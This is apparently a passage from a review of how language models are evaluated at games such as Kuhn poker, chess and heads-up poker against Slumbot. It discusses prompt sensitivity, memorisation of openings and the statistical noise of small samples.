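Changing a prompt can greatly change how a model plays. In Kuhn poker, OLMo's actions mostly varied with the situation under an earlier version of Kingston and colleagues' prompts but never did under the later one. Mistral changed in the opposite direction. Asking a model for its beliefs may also affect its play, and *WOLF* (2025) warns about prompts that ask agents to evaluate themselves. Kingston and colleagues limit this effect by asking only after the model has chosen its action.

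The gap between models' beliefs and actions seems to depend less on wording than any particular move does. When Kingston and colleagues made the models' output slightly more random, the number of cases in which a model's action never varied fell from 16 to 5 out of 46, but the results on beliefs barely changed. Sobotka and colleagues' results also held when they changed the labels of the actions or the order of the prompt.

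Models may also have memorised familiar games. The models in Game Arena all favoured the same chess opening, the Sicilian Defence, but when Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues started games from 20 different openings, the ranking stayed nearly the same. Sobotka and colleagues drew the payoffs of their two-action games at random, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Memorisation casts more doubt on high scores than on low ones, and a memorised equilibrium wouldn't reveal what a particular opponent wants.

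Small samples can produce implausible rankings. In *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026), each language model played 100 hands of poker against the program Slumbot. The small model Qwen3-4B won an average of 1.5 big blinds per hand, while GPT-5 lost 0.7. Strong professionals, by comparison, win about 0.05 per hand.

Provost and colleagues reduce the effect of luck with a statistical adjustment that makes each hand as informative as ten ordinary ones. After 5,000 hands, their uncertainty for GPT-5.3 was 3 big blinds per hundred hands. With only 100 hands and no adjustment, it would have been about 64. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues deal every sequence of cards twice, swapping the players' seats the second time, and use far more hands.

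SOM's results come from only 50 rounds of the number game against each group of opponents. Even if the rounds were independent, a win rate near one half would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. SOM led level-k reasoning by 22 points against the mixed group, but by only 2 points against opponents that kept notes on their mistakes, which is far too little to tell the methods apart.
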